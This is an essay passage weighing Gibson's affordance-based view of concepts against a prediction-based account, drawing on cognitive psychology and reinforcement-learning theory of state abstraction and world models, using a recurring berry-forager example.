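The more serious disagreement is over whether an animal needs a model at all. With the approaching ball, it might not, because the ratio of the ball's visual angle to that angle's rate of growth gives the time until the collision, and this ratio is already available in the light. Gibson could have accepted that using the ratio is prediction, if "prediction" only means using present information about the future. But an animal can respond to the ratio without predicting in the sense of running an inner model forwards.

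We can test the two accounts by taking the light away. An animal with a model should continue for a time, while one guided only by present light should go astray. People can close their eyes and walk fairly accurately to a spot several metres away that they have just looked at, so something in them keeps track of a place they no longer see. Bruineberg and colleagues could call this a state of readiness instead of a model, but the readiness would have to change with every step as the distance does, so it would do much of what others want a model to do. Other skills, such as dodging, may rely on the light throughout, and affordances need not all have the same explanation.

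### Predicting one's own acts and predicting the world

Whatever the mechanism, people use "prediction" for two tasks that bear differently on concepts. One is to predict the result of an action one might take:

P(result | thing, action).

The other is to predict distant parts of the world from the thing itself, whatever one does:

P(distant fact | thing).

Pezzulo and colleagues define a world model as covering both the effects of the agent's actions and the changes the environment undergoes by itself. Nervous systems separate the two to some extent. When an animal moves, its motor system sends a copy of the command, or of the expected sensations, to its sensory systems. The sensory systems subtract the effects of the movement, so what remains is more likely to come from outside.

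An animal might do the first task while doing hardly any of the second. Pezzulo and colleagues discuss recordings from 109 neurons in an immobilised worm, *C. elegans*. Although the worm couldn't move or receive feedback, its neurons went through patterns that correspond to crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret these patterns as a minimal model of the worm's own movements, one that need not include much about its surroundings.

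Perceiving affordances is compatible with predicting the results of one's own actions. If a person groups things by whether an attempt to throw them would succeed, the group consists of the things that person can throw, so the prediction and the action-relative concept pick out the same things. Some systems in reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error) even store all their knowledge as predictions about their own actions.

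Predictions about the rest of the world can group objects differently. The stone, the apple and the snowball belong together as things to throw. But if someone leaves all three on a sunny windowsill for a month, the snowball will melt within hours, the apple will rot and the stone will still be there. A concept that summarises what each object lets us predict about next month has to separate them.

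Many actions involve both tasks. Whether a lion can catch a gazelle depends on the lion's speed and on where the gazelle will run. The conflict remains, because the lion could predict the gazelle's path and still have no concept that groups gazelles by anything except how to catch them.

Predictive processing could therefore be right without Wentworth's account of concepts being right. Predictive processing is a theory about how the brain handles sensory input, much of which concerns nearby things and depends on what the body does next, whereas Wentworth's claim is about what remains informative far away. A brain could predict very well in Friston's sense and still sort the world mainly by what the organism can do with it.

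## Can affordances explain concepts as well as perception?

Gibson denied that perceiving an affordance involves applying a concept, even though someone who sees that a stone is throwable has, in a way, grouped it with apples and snowballs. Under the heading "To perceive an affordance is not to classify an object", he wrote that a stone can be a missile but also a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob, and that none of these uses excludes the others.

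Gibson was arguing against the idea that things fall into fixed classes, each with its own name and defining features. A camper who has left her hammer at home will find nothing in the class "hammer", but she will pick up a stone if she looks for something that can drive in a tent peg. Gibson also cited the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that things with the same name need not share any defining feature and may have only a "family resemblance". People can therefore learn what to do with things without classifying or labelling them.

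This is a good argument against definitions, but it does little to weaken the prediction-based account. If "stone" is a summary of properties that usually occur together, it needs no defining features and doesn't tie the stone to a single use. The summary even helps the camper, who can expect a stone to be hard and heavy.

Gibson's account of perception also leaves unexplained much of what concepts do. The philosopher Edouard Machery defines a concept as a body of knowledge in long-term memory that people use by default when making judgments. Lying in bed, the camper can remember the stone, infer that frost won't spoil it and tell a friend where it is, although no light from it reaches her eyes. She can also combine concepts freely. If she can think that the stone is hard and the bread is fresh, she can think that the bread is hard, or that no stone on the beach is heavy enough.

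### From movements to concepts

*An Affordance-Based Approach to the Origins of Concepts* (Heras-Escribano, Travieso and Lobo, 2024) begins with habits. Someone who has opened many doors expects the next one to swing on a vertical hinge, even if nothing in the light reaching their eyes shows how it will turn. With practice, such expectations become a readiness to move in certain ways, and then habits. Heras-Escribano and colleagues call this practical knowledge of what usually follows an action an *embodied concept*. Embodied concepts don't require words, so infants and some animals can have them. The idea is meant to link the perception of affordances to the concepts that come with language, but the theory doesn't try to explain linguistic concepts in full.

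An embodied concept of doors is a set of expectations about the results of one's own actions. It explains some memory and a simple kind of inference, but it does not help a person who wonders how old a door is.

Vosgerau (2024), in *Ecological Empiricism*, describes the path to full concepts in more detail:

1. A baby moves without meaning to, even before birth. Some movements regularly produce a sensation, such as pressure on the hand when the arm hits a wall. By learning these patterns, the baby learns what Vosgerau calls basic affordances, such as being soft or being something one can bump into.
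2. The baby can now repeat a movement on purpose to get the sensation again. As she explores, she learns which visible features go with which basic affordances, so things begin to look soft or solid before she touches them.
3. She learns to ignore the part her own movements play and treats what remains as a property of the object. "Something I can bump into" becomes *solid*, and "something I can sit on" becomes *seat*.

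Vosgerau only sketches the third step, which turns an affordance into a concept. He suggests that the child predicts and discounts the effects of her own movements, much as nervous systems do whenever an animal moves. He adds that the concept never completely loses its connection with the body. A person who thinks of something as a seat still has the information that she can sit on it.

However, the more fully the child discounts her own movements, the less the concept depends on what she in particular can do. *Seat* still depends on her body, but *solid* hardly does, because a wall that stops her hand will also stop a ball. Vosgerau may therefore have explained how a child who starts from her own actions arrives at the kind of concepts the prediction-based account describes.

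Vosgerau uses the same idea to explain which properties are *natural*, meaning roughly that they belong to the structure of the world and aren't just our invention. He proposes that natural properties are those we discover by interacting with things. If someone turns a shell in her hand and finds it green from one angle and blue from another, she has discovered that it shimmers, so shimmering is natural. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the property "grue" as an example of an unnatural one. In Vosgerau's version, a thing is grue if it is green at one time and blue at a certain later time, and Vosgerau thinks no action reveals this in the way that turning the shell reveals shimmering. One could object that she only has to keep the thing until the later date and look again. He might reply that she can turn the shell as often as she likes but can wait for that date only once, so she can't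 learn a regular pattern.

On this view, naturalness is a matter of degree because some patterns are more reliable than others. Being hard is more natural than looking solid, since a paper chair can look like a wooden one. Being able to pierce is more natural than being a fork, which depends partly on social convention. Vosgerau thinks scientific measurement, which he treats as a complex action, comes closest to perfect reliability, though a thermometer can be slightly inaccurate because its glass expands along with the mercury. He concludes that measurable properties are the most natural if we are asking about the structure of the world, whereas properties that simple movements reveal, such as hardness, are the most natural if we are asking about the mind. Since reliable patterns support good predictions, his standard for the structure of the world is close to the prediction-based account,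 except that in his account every prediction begins with a person's action.

### Thinking about what is absent

Bruineberg and colleagues use the term *skilled intentionality* for the ability to respond to several affordances at once while ignoring those that don't matter at the moment. They extend this idea to things a person can't currently perceive. For example, someone in an Amsterdam flat with the curtains closed can tell from the kitchen clock that it is time to leave for the tram. She can't see the tram, but the clock is informative about it because drivers keep to a timetable.

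Bruineberg and colleagues explain imagination in the same way. Their example is *The End of Sitting*, a rock-like installation in Amsterdam that people lean against in various positions instead of sitting. When its architects designed a similar one for Chicago, they could anticipate how visitors would use it because they had watched people in Amsterdam and tried the installation themselves. People lean in much the same way in both cities, although the architects had to allow for differences in build. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that this kind of imagination is a form of anticipation and doesn't require mental representations.

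The similarity between the two cities explains why the architects' expectations were likely to be right, but not how the architects formed them. They could look at a scale model in their studio, but they also had to remember what they had seen and adjust it for different bodies, which looks a lot like inference from stored knowledge. Another difficulty is that the same sight can be informative about many absent things. A fridge, for instance, makes both beer and milk likely. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that a skilled person is open only to what is relevant, but this doesn't explain how she recognises what is relevant.

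Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, keeps the idea of mental representations but judges them by how well they serve a purpose. A person can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities lie. The pepper mill represents Kaunas only while somebody uses it that way. Pesonen thinks *mental models* are similar, because people construct them from what they know to draw inferences for the task at hand.

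Models are especially useful when goals change. Suppose an office worker gets a new task at the same desk. Her old habits may now be wrong, and learning new ones by trial and error would be slow and might overwrite the old ones. If she has a model of what each action leads to, she can immediately change what she does. She can also use the model to think about the office when she is at home. Pesonen regards concepts as stores of knowledge that people use to build such models. The concept *bird*, for example, includes knowledge of how wings make flight possible.

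This accounts for memory, inference and thought about absent things, but only by bringing back the inner model that Gibson wanted to avoid. A person's purpose affects which model she builds, but Pesonen accepts that a model could hardly support correct inferences without capturing something important about its target, such as causal structure. Knowledge that serves many different purposes may therefore be much the same as knowledge that is good for prediction.

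### Why *chair* suits both accounts

For many everyday categories, grouping by action and grouping for prediction give the same result. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, studied this by comparing words at three levels of generality, such as *furniture*, *chair* and *kitchen chair*. The 90 words came from nine groups, including tools, clothing and vehicles. Each of 200 students received nine words and had 75 seconds per word to list attributes of the things it named. Twenty students saw each word, and the researchers kept only attributes that at least six of them listed. In further experiments, they compared the movements people make when using the objects, and measured how much the objects' outlines overlapped when drawn at the same size and orientation.

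They called one level of categories *basic*. They found that it was the most general level at which things share many attributes, have similar shapes and involve similar movements when people interact with them. *Chair* is at this level because people sit down on most chairs in much the same way, while there is no single way of using furniture. Basic categories are also the first that people apply when they perceive things and the first that children name.

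Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level in terms of *cue validity*. The cue validity of an attribute for a category is

P(category | attribute),

and the category's total cue validity is the sum for all the attributes its members have in common. Suppose a house contains two kitchen chairs, two armchairs and four tables, all with legs, and nothing else in it has legs, a seat or a back. If we count only these three attributes, the totals are:

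- *furniture*: 1 for legs, the only attribute all eight pieces share;
- *chair*: 1 for a seat, 1 for a back and 0.5 for legs, or 2.5 altogether;
- *kitchen chair*: 0.5 for a seat, 0.5 for a back and 0.25 for legs, or 1.25 altogether.

*Chair* has the highest total because its members have a lot in common with each other and little in common with other things.

This explanation is close to the prediction-based account, but it also includes being able to sit on a chair among the chair's attributes. Rosch and colleagues explicitly left open whether movements or material properties are more fundamental, so their results don't favour either account.

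Their choice of words may also have made the agreement look more general than it is. They excluded general categories that cut across many others, and gave *food* as an example. *Food* groups plants and animals together by what people can do with them. Also, people make chairs for sitting on, so it isn't surprising that a chair's shape matches its use. Even among the words they kept, grouping by purpose can differ from grouping by movement. A hammer, a saw and a screwdriver are all useful for building a shed, but each requires a different movement.

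### Things to save from a fire

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people make up to achieve a goal. One of his examples is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have little else in common. A category based on shared attributes would group the dog with a fox in the woods rather than with the stereo.

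Barsalou argued from examples that such categories cut across the ways attributes normally go together, but he didn't test this. His experiments tested whether people treat these collections as real categories. In the first, participants read short descriptions of situations and saw eight sets of six items. The categories included "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and "things that could fall on your head". For each set, participants picked out the members of the category and then ranked all six items by how well they fitted it.

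Barsalou found that some items were better examples of an ad hoc category than others, and that these differences were as marked as in ordinary categories such as *fruit*. But further experiments showed that ad hoc categories were much less well established in memory, with weaker associations both from category to member and from member to category.

One interpretation is that people remember concepts such as *dog* and *stereo* and use them to work out what to save. They know that a dog can't open the front door and that a stereo is expensive, and their goal makes these facts relevant. They could then make action-relative concepts on demand from concepts that are good for prediction.

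However, Barsalou attributes these categories' weakness in memory to how rarely people think about them. He suggests that an ad hoc category could become as well established as an ordinary one through frequent use. A firefighter might have a ready-made concept of what to save first. The experiments therefore don't show that people remember concepts better when they are made for prediction.

### Prime numbers, electrons and justice

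It is harder to see how concepts such as *prime number*, *electron* and *justice* could depend on action. Still, one can connect prime numbers with arranging objects. Twelve pebbles will make a rectangle of three rows of four, but the only rectangle thirteen will make is a single line. A child could learn to recognise small primes this way.

The number 91 shows the problem. Someone who tries to arrange 91 pebbles in a rectangle might fail and give up, but 91 still isn't prime, because seven rows of thirteen would work. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on her skill with pebbles, unlike whether a ledge is a seat for her, which depends on the length of her legs. Arranging pebbles also can't show that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid proved this by taking any finite list of primes, multiplying them together and adding one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any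 prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list.

Pesonen regards precisely defined concepts, such as *even number*, as exceptions and says we grasp them through a mixture of innate abilities and cultural practices. That may explain how people learn the concept *prime number*, but it doesn't explain why 91 falls outside it. The prediction-based account also has difficulties with such concepts. An ideal reasoner has no uncertainty about whether 13 is prime, so this fact has zero entropy and no mutual information with anything else.

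*Electron* suits Vosgerau's theory better because he counts measurement as an action. A physicist can bend a beam of electrons with a magnet, or watch charged oil drops move in an electric field. These actions have little in common, so if the concept consisted of what she does, she would have two concepts. She has one because a single kind of particle explains both results and helps her predict the outcomes of new experiments. Vosgerau can accept much of this. He says that *heat* becomes more abstract as we discover how many different actions it matters for, and that we trust measurements partly because of how well they fit our models. But in that case, explanation and prediction are what make *electron* a single concept, and the physicist's actions provide the evidence.

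*Justice* is much more closely tied to action. Returning a lost wallet and acquitting an innocent person involve different movements, but justice requires both. Bruineberg and colleagues explain many norms by established practices, such as whispering in a library. Established practices can't fully explain justice, because slavery was one in many societies and some members of those societies judged it unjust. People also call ancient verdicts unjust even though they can no longer do anything about them. So justice concerns what people should do, but it doesn't follow from what any one person can do or what most people usually do.

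A defender of the action-based view can reply that all three concepts guide action. If a gardener knows that 13 is prime, she won't try to plant 13 seedlings in several equal rows. Engineers use what they know about electrons to build microscopes, and voters act on their ideas of justice. But almost any true belief can guide some action. The prediction-based account also implies that good concepts are useful, so their usefulness doesn't show that action determines what they apply to.

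The reply becomes empty if thinking counts as an action. Vosgerau, who treats thinking as an action mainly for illustration, says that a measurable property "affords being known". Bruineberg and colleagues count as an affordance the possibility of correctly judging that a paper is in English. If electrons are just the things that afford being judged to be electrons, then every concept is based on an affordance, even *grue*. Uexküll's claim about objects and actions has the same problem if telling things apart counts as an action.

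To avoid this, a defender has to describe the action without using the concept, and explain how a change in the agent's abilities or goals would change which things fall under the concept. This is easy for *seat*, because we can describe sitting as a movement of the body, and longer legs make higher ledges usable as seats. For *prime number*, we can describe arranging pebbles without mentioning primes, but no change in the person arranging them would make 91 prime. Moral philosophers still dispute whether what is just varies with people's goals, so it is unclear whether a defender can give such an explanation for *justice*.

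## Does a representation built for choosing actions differ from one built for prediction?

A person who knows only that something is a seat can sit on it, but can't tell whether it will float or burn. Researchers in reinforcement learning can compare exactly what an agent needs to know for choosing actions and for prediction. They list every state the agent could be in, define success, and work out which differences between states it can ignore without choosing worse, and which it can ignore without predicting worse.

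Their usual setting is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The agent then receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy brings the largest expected total of rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the agent takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards, the value of that action is

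Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states and V*(s′) is the value of the best action in s′.

### Five conditions for merging states

A state abstraction is a function that assigns each state to a class, and the agent sees only the class. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a dissertation, gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent needs to know how far along the hallway it is, but not how far it is from either wall, so it can treat all positions equally far along the hallway as one.

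Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared five conditions that two states, s₁ and s₂, might have to meet before an agent merges them. From the strictest to the loosest, they are:

1. The states agree in rewards and transitions. For every action a and every class c, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), where the sums run over the states s′ in c.
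2. Every action has the same value in both states, whatever policy π the agent follows afterwards: Qπ(s₁, a) = Qπ(s₂, a).
3. Every action has the same value in both states if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards: Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a).
4. The same action is best in both states and has the same value in both, so V*(s₁) = V*(s₂).
5. The same action is best in both states: π*(s₁) = π*(s₂).

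Any two states that meet one condition also meet those below it, so the classes can get coarser down the list. For example, if every action has the same value in both states, the best action must be the same and equally valuable. But two states can share a best action and its value while differing in how bad the other actions are. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent can move about or change a colour, with a larger penalty for some colours than for others. Changing the colour is never worthwhile. An agent that keeps the value of every action must still track the colour, because the penalty depends on it, but an agent that keeps only the best action and its value can forget the colour.

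Coarser classes come with weaker guarantees. Walsh and colleagues report that an agent can find the best policy by planning with classes alone, as long as merged states share at least a best action and its value. An agent that doesn't know the rewards and transitions can instead use Q-learning, estimating each action's value and correcting the estimate after every step. It learns the best policy if each action has the same value across merged states. If merged states share only a best action and its value, the estimates may never settle while the agent's behaviour keeps changing, although the right actions still have the highest estimates.

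Planning and learning can both go wrong when merged states share only a best action. Suppose a forager can walk to a near bush with berries worth 1 point, or lose 1 point walking to a far bush with berries worth 10. The best action at either bush is to eat, so she merges them into "places to eat". Grouping the bushes only by what to do there leaves out the difference in value that she needs to choose between them. She expects the average, 5.5 points, at both, so she sees no reason to walk farther. She goes to the near bush and gets 1 point, when she could have had 9.

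Researchers are still working out exactly how such conditions relate. Walsh and colleagues treat *bisimulation*, a standard test of whether two states behave alike, as an example of the strictest condition. But *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argues that bisimulation allows coarser classes than that condition does.

### Three kinds of berry

Suppose the forager comes to one bush each day, and its berries are equally likely to be red, blue or white. Their colour also predicts which bird will visit the bush the next morning.

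| Berries | Points for eating | Points for leaving | Next morning's bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | Thrush |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | Robin |
| White | −10 | 0 | Pigeon |

She needs only two classes, edible and poisonous, to choose well. Eating the edible berries and leaving the poisonous ones earns her two-thirds of a point a day on average, and knowing the exact colour would not raise that average. Each action has the same value at a red bush as at a blue one.

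She needs all three colours to predict which bird will visit. The colour carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information about the bird, while "edible or poisonous" carries only 0.92 bits. If she knows only whether a bush is edible or poisonous, she can tell that a pigeon will visit the poisonous bush, but she has to guess between a thrush and a robin at an edible one.

Even the strictest of the five conditions, agreement in rewards and transitions, doesn't by itself require three classes. It does require them if the forager already puts the thrush's morning and the robin's morning in different classes, since red and blue bushes then lead to different classes. But the birds don't yet affect her rewards, so she can merge the mornings, and then she can merge the bushes too. The condition therefore leaves open what she has to predict, and Wentworth's appeal to distance was meant to fill that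 gap.

Now suppose she can also wait at the bush instead of eating or leaving, and she earns 5 points if a thrush comes but loses 2 if another bird does. She needs three classes again, because she should wait at a red bush, eat at a blue one and leave a white one. With all three, she averages 2 points a day. If she sees only "edible" and "poisonous", her best policy is to wait at every edible bush, which averages 1 point. If her map of the woods recorded only where the edible berries are, she would have to go back and look at the bushes again to find the thrush.

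### Affordances and values as targets for prediction

The forager merged bushes by what she *should* do at them. Gibson's affordances concern what an animal *can* do. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turned this idea into a definition for Markov decision processes. For each action a, they specify an *intent*, I, which gives the next states that the action should lead to and how likely each should be. A state satisfies the intent to a degree ε if

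d(I(s), T(· | s, a)) ≤ ε,

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and the actual probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The agent's affordances are the pairs of states and actions that pass this test.

Suppose the intent of an action is to move one cell to the left on a grid. If the action works nine times in ten on open floor and never works beside the left-hand wall, d is 0.1 on open floor and 1 beside the wall. Any tolerance ε of at least 0.1 but less than 1 therefore makes "move left" an affordance everywhere except beside the wall. With ε at 0.5, the action has to work at least half the time. Choosing ε is similar to the choice Franchak and Adolph described for doorways, where researchers decide what success rate counts as being able to get through.

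Like Gibson, Khetarpal and colleagues separate what an agent can do from what it wants. A coffee machine affords making coffee even if the agent has an upset stomach and drinking the coffee would bring a negative reward. But they define an affordance by what will happen after the action, so an agent that knows its affordances has a *partial model* of its environment, which approximately predicts the results of its feasible actions and leaves out the rest.

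They prove that planning with the intents instead of the actual transitions costs at most

2εγR / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and ε is now the largest sum of the differences between intended and actual probabilities. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 1.8R, out of a possible total of 10R. A partial model can also be easier to learn from limited experience, because the agent has fewer probabilities to estimate. The risk is that too strict a test excludes actions the agent needs. When Khetarpal and colleagues planned routes through a grid whose actions sometimes failed, a stricter test led to larger losses.

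In the same year, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues asked a related question in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*: how much of the world does a model have to get right if the agent will use it only to calculate values? To calculate the value of a policy π, an agent repeatedly computes

Σ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)],

where the outer sum runs over actions, the inner sum over next states, and v is its current estimate of how good each state is. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment if it gives the same answer as the environment for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v.

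If the forager's v gives every morning the same value whichever bird comes, a model that always predicts a robin is value equivalent to the real woods. If she adds a v that assigns a higher value to mornings with a thrush, the model has to get the probability of a thrush right. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the woods, and when the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model is. So the difference between a model for choice and a model for prediction is a matter of degree and depends on how many things the agent might come to value.

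### Describing states by their outcomes

An agent that faces several tasks needs classes it can reuse across them. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, propose describing states by predictions of *outcomes*, which are features of the environment that are relevant to reward but not specific to any one task. They did the research between 2018 and 2021 but posted the manuscript only in April 2026. Their introduction gives the example of opening a door, a skill that doesn't depend on the door's colour or the key's shape. An agent can use the skill on new doors if its classes leave out those details.

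Vereecken and colleagues also show what can go wrong when an agent merges states. In their example, action a leads from one state to state 2a, and action b leads from the same state to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3, but from 2b to state 4. An agent that merges 2a and 2b can no longer tell where action a will take it unless it remembers what it did before. Because the past still helps to predict the future, the merged class isn't a summary statistic of the agent's past in the terms of the prediction-based account.

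They prove that classes built from outcomes let an agent transfer an optimal policy from one task to another, but only for tasks in which a fixed plan works as well as reacting to each new state. They also add reusable skills, each covering part of a task, because tasks may share too few classes for a whole policy to transfer. In their experiments, agents learned these skills from demonstrations and then learned new tasks considerably faster.

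This approach still requires somebody to choose the outcomes. If the forager's outcomes are nourishment and poisoning, she has two classes of bush, and if they also include the birds, she has three.

### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They define a *world model* as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that other researchers use the phrase more loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators.

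Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. The simplest goals are to bring about certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals string these together into a sequence of n subgoals, where n is the *depth* of the goal, and can include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

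The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is perfect (δ = 0) at goals of depth 101. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, if it does so at goals of depth 1,001. An agent with even this low success rate on such long goals must therefore have an accurate model.

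In the proof, an experimenter makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose that waiting at a red bush now brings a thrush on only 70 per cent of mornings. The agent can succeed either by seeing the thrush on at most k mornings out of 100 or by seeing it on more than k, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches about 70. By varying k, the experimenter can infer the probability from the agent's choices without looking inside it.

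The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next state. If such an agent wants a thrush immediately, it needs to know only that waiting is more likely than eating to bring one, and it will wait whether the chance is 70 per cent or 20. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour places no limits on any single transition probability, even if all its choices are optimal. Uexküll's tick also responds only to the cue in front of it, and the theorem does not require it to know how often mammals pass its twig.

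The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 101 may have an error of about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The agent could behave the same way whether the event happened once in a thousand times or never.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which was smaller for agents that could achieve deeper goals. This is encouraging, but a real environment such as a wood or a kitchen has far more than 20 states.

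The theorem bears on an old dispute in robotics. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a loop of perception and action without explicit representations, a view similar to Gibson's. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can achieve many long-term goals without learning how its environment works. But they prove only that the policy contains this information. The agent may never use it as a model, so Brooks could still be right that nothing inside the agent resembles a map.

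The theorem's main limitation for concepts is that it starts from a fixed list of states. It assumes that the agent can already tell a thrush from a robin and has goals that involve them. If the forager has no goals that depend on which bird comes, the theorem doesn't show that she knows anything about birds. The theorem supports the view that an agent with enough goals needs a good predictive model, but not that every capable agent will draw the same distinctions.

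Flexibility also includes adapting to changes in the environment. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to many such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Adapting in this way takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a stable environment. When two variables always change together, the forager can often plan well without knowing which influences the other, but if something might interfere with one of them, she needs to know.

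Richens and colleagues said it was unclear what an agent would have to learn about facts it couldn't observe. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims that the theorem's conclusion still holds when agents see only part of the state and when chance plays a larger role. That would make the result more relevant to animals, which never see everything that matters to them.

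### Ways of moving through a scene

Brain imaging provides some evidence about which distinctions people's visual systems make. In *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior, brains, and deep neural networks* (2025), Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam showed participants photographs of indoor and outdoor places and asked which of six ways of moving each place allowed, such as walking, swimming or climbing. They also recorded brain activity while people viewed the scenes, and checked whether scenes that allowed similar movements produced similar patterns of activity.

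Photographs of places that allow similar movements produced similar activity in the areas of visual cortex that respond most strongly to scenes. The objects, materials and type of place in the photographs didn't fully explain this similarity, and it appeared whatever task the participants were doing in the scanner. Artificial neural networks trained to recognise objects or scenes captured the possible movements less well than the objects present. Training networks directly on the movements brought them closer to people's answers about which movements were possible, but none matched those answers completely.

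This suggests that people's visual systems keep information about possible actions that is of little use for naming what is in a picture. The result is weaker evidence against the prediction-based account, because naming a scene differs from predicting distant parts of the world. Knowing that one can swim in a place also helps predict what grows nearby and how warm the air will be at night, because the water affects both. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need scenes that allow the same movements but lead to different predictions about distant things.

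### When a summary has to leave something out

The forager could avoid choosing between her purposes by remembering all three colours, which would serve her whether she wanted food, a thrush or a forecast of the next morning's bird. Any summary statistic is likewise *lossless* for the facts it is meant to predict, so it will serve any goal that depends only on those facts, and nobody has to know the goal before making the statistic.

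If she has room for only two classes, the best division for food is white against the rest. For the thrush, it is red against the rest, which averages 1.67 points a day because she waits at red bushes and leaves the others. Separating blue averages 1.33, and separating white averages 1. All three divisions carry the same 0.92 bits about the birds, so she can't use the amount of information to choose between them. A *lossy* summary discards some information, and which loss is acceptable depends on what she wants to do.

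If one bird were much more common than the others, some divisions would carry more bits than others. But choosing a division by bits also involves deciding what matters, because it treats a bit about the thrush and a bit about the pigeon as equally important.

Even agents with the same goal could also apply the same rule to the same states and end up with different classes, if the rule tolerates small errors. Suppose an agent merges states whose values differ by no more than 0.1, and three states have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The agent can merge the middle state with either neighbour, but it can't merge all three because the outer two differ by 0.2. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists several approximate conditions with this problem.

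How much this matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on the size of the summaries. In Wentworth's simulated network, the information that reached distant regions was compact enough for a mind to keep all of it, whatever its goals. The information about a forest or a city that reaches distant regions may be far more than any animal can store, in which case animals with different needs would have reason to keep different parts.

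## Can concepts tied to action be recovered from information that travels far?

A mind could keep all the information about a forest that reaches distant places and still discard most of the forest's detail. If the discarded detail determines whether a branch will hold a climber, the mind can't tell which branches are safe. Otherwise, it can work out the climber's categories when it needs them, even if it has never sorted branches that way before.

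### A condition for recovery

Neither Gibson nor Wentworth states this question precisely, so the condition below is a new one that combines their ideas. Let E stand for the facts about the environment and B for the facts about an agent's body and abilities. Let A be the answer to whether the agent can perform a certain action there, which depends on both:

A = f(E, B).

Now let S be the summary of E that reaches distant places. The affordance is *recoverable* if

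H(A | S, B) = 0,

which means that someone who knows S and B has no uncertainty left about A. Wentworth and Lorell use the same test to decide whether one variable is a function of another, and they allow small errors by letting the remaining entropy be slightly above zero. Affordances need a similar allowance. Where success depends partly on chance, A can be the probability of success instead of a yes or no.

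To show that an affordance isn't recoverable, one has to find two environments that have the same summary but offer the same body different possibilities. For example, if a sound branch and a rotten one differ only in ways that never reach the observer, she can't tell which will hold her.

The condition treats the body as known because an agent takes it with her and doesn't need to learn about it from a distance. It is also only about whether a mind has what it needs to form a concept. A mind that knows the height of every branch could list those between 2 and 3 metres up, but it may never have a reason to do so.

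Bill Benzon, a reader of Wentworth's work, has tentatively gone further and suggested that Gibson's affordances are themselves the low-dimensional summaries (A = S in the notation above). This can't be right in general, because A changes with the body, while S describes only the environment. A weaker version is more plausible, that one can calculate affordances from the summaries together with facts about the body.

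### How precisely must a step's height be known?

Suppose step heights are spread evenly between 20 and 100 centimetres, and a person can climb any step up to 0.88 of their leg length, the ratio from the stair studies. An adult with 80-centimetre legs can then climb steps up to 70.4 centimetres high, and a child with 60-centimetre legs can climb steps up to 52.8 centimetres high. An observer who knows a step's exact height and a person's leg length can tell whether that person can climb it. The condition therefore holds for both people if the exact height reaches the observer.

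But suppose the observer learns only whether the step is higher than 60 centimetres. Before learning this, she knows that the adult can climb (70.4 − 20) / 80 = 0.63 of all steps. Her uncertainty is

−0.63 log₂ 0.63 − 0.37 log₂ 0.37 ≈ 0.95 bits.

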